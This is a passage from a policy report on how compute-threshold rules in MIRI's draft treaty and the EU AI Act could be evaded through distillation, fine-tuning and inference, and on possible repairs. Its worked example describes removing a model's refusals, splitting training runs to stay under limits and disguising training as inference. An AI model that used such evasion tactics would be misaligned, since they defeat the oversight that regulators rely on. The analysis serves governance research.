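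Applying these lines to cases from earlier sections gives a fairly clear picture of what the treaty would stop.

| Training | Approximate FLOP | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals from Llama 3 70B | 7 × 10^17 | Free |
| Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 answers | 1.5 × 10^21 | Free |
| Training a model once on 400 billion tokens of a teacher's text | 8 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
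| The reinforcement learning run that produced R1-Zero | 1.1 × 10^23 | Banned |
| The same run on Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 × 10^23 | Banned |

The post-training limit roughly separates copying a teacher model, which takes less compute, from large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes more. This is useful because reinforcement learning is the better-documented way to improve a model without a stronger teacher. But someone could still fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 160 billion tokens before reaching the limit.

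The group in the example used exactly 10^22 FLOP, so it could go ahead without telling anyone. With slightly more, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's variant with the same limits, is more lenient because a developer has permission if the international agency hasn't replied after 30 days. The definitions don't say whether compute from successive runs on one model is added together, so the group could stay below the limit by dividing its training into several jobs.

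The draft has no separate rule for distillation. Training on a teacher's outputs counts like any other training, and the teacher's own compute doesn't count. But above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only methods on an approved list, and the draft's definition of those methods covers data generation. Inspectors could therefore forbid distillation, or allow it only from certain teachers. They might need to, because training a new student from scratch on an old model's outputs counts as pretraining, which has a limit ten times higher than post-training. The draft also bans research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds.

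MIRI's cluster limit would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, using eight-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. At the same rate it would reach the post-training limit in 73 days, so the cluster limit does much less to enforce the ban on post-training than the ban on large new runs. One reader of MIRI's post objected that if 10^20 FLOP turned out to be enough for superintelligence, no government could enforce a limit that low, so the plan shouldn't depend on one.

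Algorithmic progress has also reduced the margin. MIRI assumed the treaty would take effect one to two years after the limits were proposed, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3-fold a year or faster. If it falls 3-fold a year, 10^24 FLOP sixteen months after August 2025 can achieve what took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP that August. If it falls 16-fold a year, the equivalent is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At either rate, a developer could now train a model better than the original DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the limit. The draft allows officials to lower the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could do so immediately for 30 days, but after that the United States and China would both have to agree.

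The draft would let people keep running existing models, including those far above the limits. Scher and colleagues' reason was that running the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If Anthropic was even nearly right in November that AI assistance had reached its doubling threshold, a treaty signed now would need the controls on inference that the draft leaves out.

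A loop of inference and training shows how large this gap is. In the earlier example, a developer used 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate solutions and 2.2 × 10^21 to train on the best of them. The EU would count both. Under MIRI's draft, the generation looks like ordinary inference and the training is too small to need approval, so the developer could repeat the cycle. Inspectors might argue that the whole loop is a single training run, because the definition of training includes "iterative self-play". But they would have to know that the two steps belonged together, which would be hard if the developer ran them at separate sites.

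### Repairs that depend on control of compute

Pistillo and Villalobos would repair the thresholds by adjusting the compute total for each method that saves training compute. Their proposals are unusually specific:

- Count fine-tuning if it takes more than 15% of the original compute. They found that it starts to improve general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at around 14.4%.
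- Assume a saving of up to tenfold when a developer trains a model with the help of an earlier one, as in distillation.
- Assume a saving of 20–76% when a developer builds a larger model out of a smaller trained one instead of starting afresh. At 76%, a run of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^25.
- Count unusually heavy inference, using the exchange rates they estimated.

The group's fine-tuning uses too little compute to count. But if a regulator applied the tenfold factor for distillation to the whole model, the model's total would be 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. Adding two orders of magnitude for inference would raise it to about 10^27. If the regulator instead used the three to four orders that Pistillo and Villalobos report for mathematics and coding, the total would reach 10^28 or 10^29, hundreds of times more than a frontier run. No model made for $17,000 is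 as capable as that total would suggest. The factors overlap and vary by task, so multiplying them gives absurd results, and a developer could fairly object to any single figure that a regulator wrote into law.

A regulator could instead add up the actual compute of every model that contributed, including teachers, which would put the example at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The main difficulty is deciding which teachers to count. Most recent collections of web text, like DeepSeek-V3's data, must contain some answers written by other companies' models, so a strict count would treat nearly every new model as a descendant of a frontier run. A workable rule would need to set a minimum amount of teacher output before a teacher's compute counts. Developers would have to keep records of their data, and companies would have to disclose training totals that they treat as secrets. This approach needs no control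 over chips if developers report honestly, but inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing to catch those who don't.

Limiting inference requires different methods, because there is no single run to measure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes limiting training to 10^27 FLOP and running AI to 10^20 FLOP per second. Reaching the inference cap would take about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. If GPT-6.2 Astra has 400 billion active parameters, its typical successful attack on AISI's hardened network averaged about 10^15 FLOP per second, one hundred-thousandth of the cap. Such a cap could restrain a company running millions of agents, but it would not affect an attacker with one server.

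*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks at what could be done about smaller users, rating 20 ways to govern inference through monitoring, verification and enforcement. Examples from the research it reviews include requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and checking which model a company is really running. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of the 20, but the rating shows only that the technology exists, and a tool that stops ordinary misuse may fail against somebody determined. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning also removes a model's internal safeguards, leaving only those that a hosting company applies from outside.

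The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on a four-point scale on the other two. The ratings are also based on evidence about four commercial providers, and Ansari treats private use of open weights as a limit on coverage. The group in the example trained the model, runs it and asks the questions itself, so no company handles its requests. Chips can be used to oversee the group only if someone else controls them. If it rented its servers, the cloud provider might notice something, but Ansari points out that inspecting individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than recording large training runs does.

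A treaty could put inspectors in data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, because in 2025 training needed much more bandwidth than inference did. This would help enforce limits on training by making it harder to train models there, but people could still run existing models, including for dangerous purposes. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. Researchers at MIRI are still working on how to detect training disguised as something else.

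### Repairs that do not need chips

Legal duties based on what a model can do are one measure that would work even if every actor had all the chips they wanted. The AI Act already allows this, since the Commission can declare that a model poses systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. An early draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, so developers could not have avoided it by using training methods that need less compute. It would also have covered the model in the example if distillation had raised its performance to that level.

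Capability triggers require somebody to test the model, and the result depends on the inference budget, the testers' skill and, as Heim and Koessler warned, the developer's honesty. A private group wouldn't submit its model for testing, so these triggers are most useful for deciding what the original developer must do before release. If the Commission gave the 10^24 FLOP model some training on a stronger model's outputs and tested it with 50 million tokens per task, it would learn most of what the group later discovered.

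American measures against distillation focus on access to the teacher model. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum on foreign distillation campaigns, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions. Existing law offers companies limited help, as Sokhansanj explains. Copyright doesn't protect text written by an AI alone, and an answer that any customer can buy is hard to protect as a trade secret. Breaking a company's terms of service isn't usually a computer crime either, since the Supreme Court narrowed the federal hacking law in 2021. But a distiller that returns under a false identity after the company has blocked it may be breaking that law. Sokhansanj wants policy to target such evasion and to make it easier for companies to share information about fraudulent accounts without violating antitrust law.

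The 50 billion tokens in the example would take 2 to 5 million exchanges at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Anthropic detected a campaign of about that size by Moonshot, so a company has a fair chance of noticing distillation on this scale. But a group could use far less data, since Muennighoff and colleagues improved a model considerably with 1,000 examples, or it could use an open-weight teacher that nobody can monitor. Distillation measures therefore protect the lead of the best closed models but do little about capabilities that open models already have. The November chip rule instead limits how much Chinese companies can do with what they have copied.

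The measures could also harm safety. Toner (2026) told the Senate that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand AI's risks. A model's full reasoning is an example, because both distillers and people who check how a model reached its answer want it.

Better security for closed weights would stop a thief from taking the teacher model instead of distilling it. The AI Act already requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, but the main difficulty is that the most capable states may still break in. Security also doesn't help when a developer publishes the weights, and the example began with a published model.

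The remaining option is to set conditions on release. Before developers publish a model's weights, a government could require them to test how dangerous the model becomes after hostile fine-tuning, or to filter dangerous material out of its training data. It could also make them wait, which would give defenders time to prepare. Release conditions are the only repair in the list that would have stopped the group before it had a model to work on. But a rule that applied only above 10^25 FLOP would not have covered that model, so the conditions would need to apply based on capability or at a much lower compute threshold. They would also have to apply in every country with a capable developer, because weights published in one country are soon available in the others.
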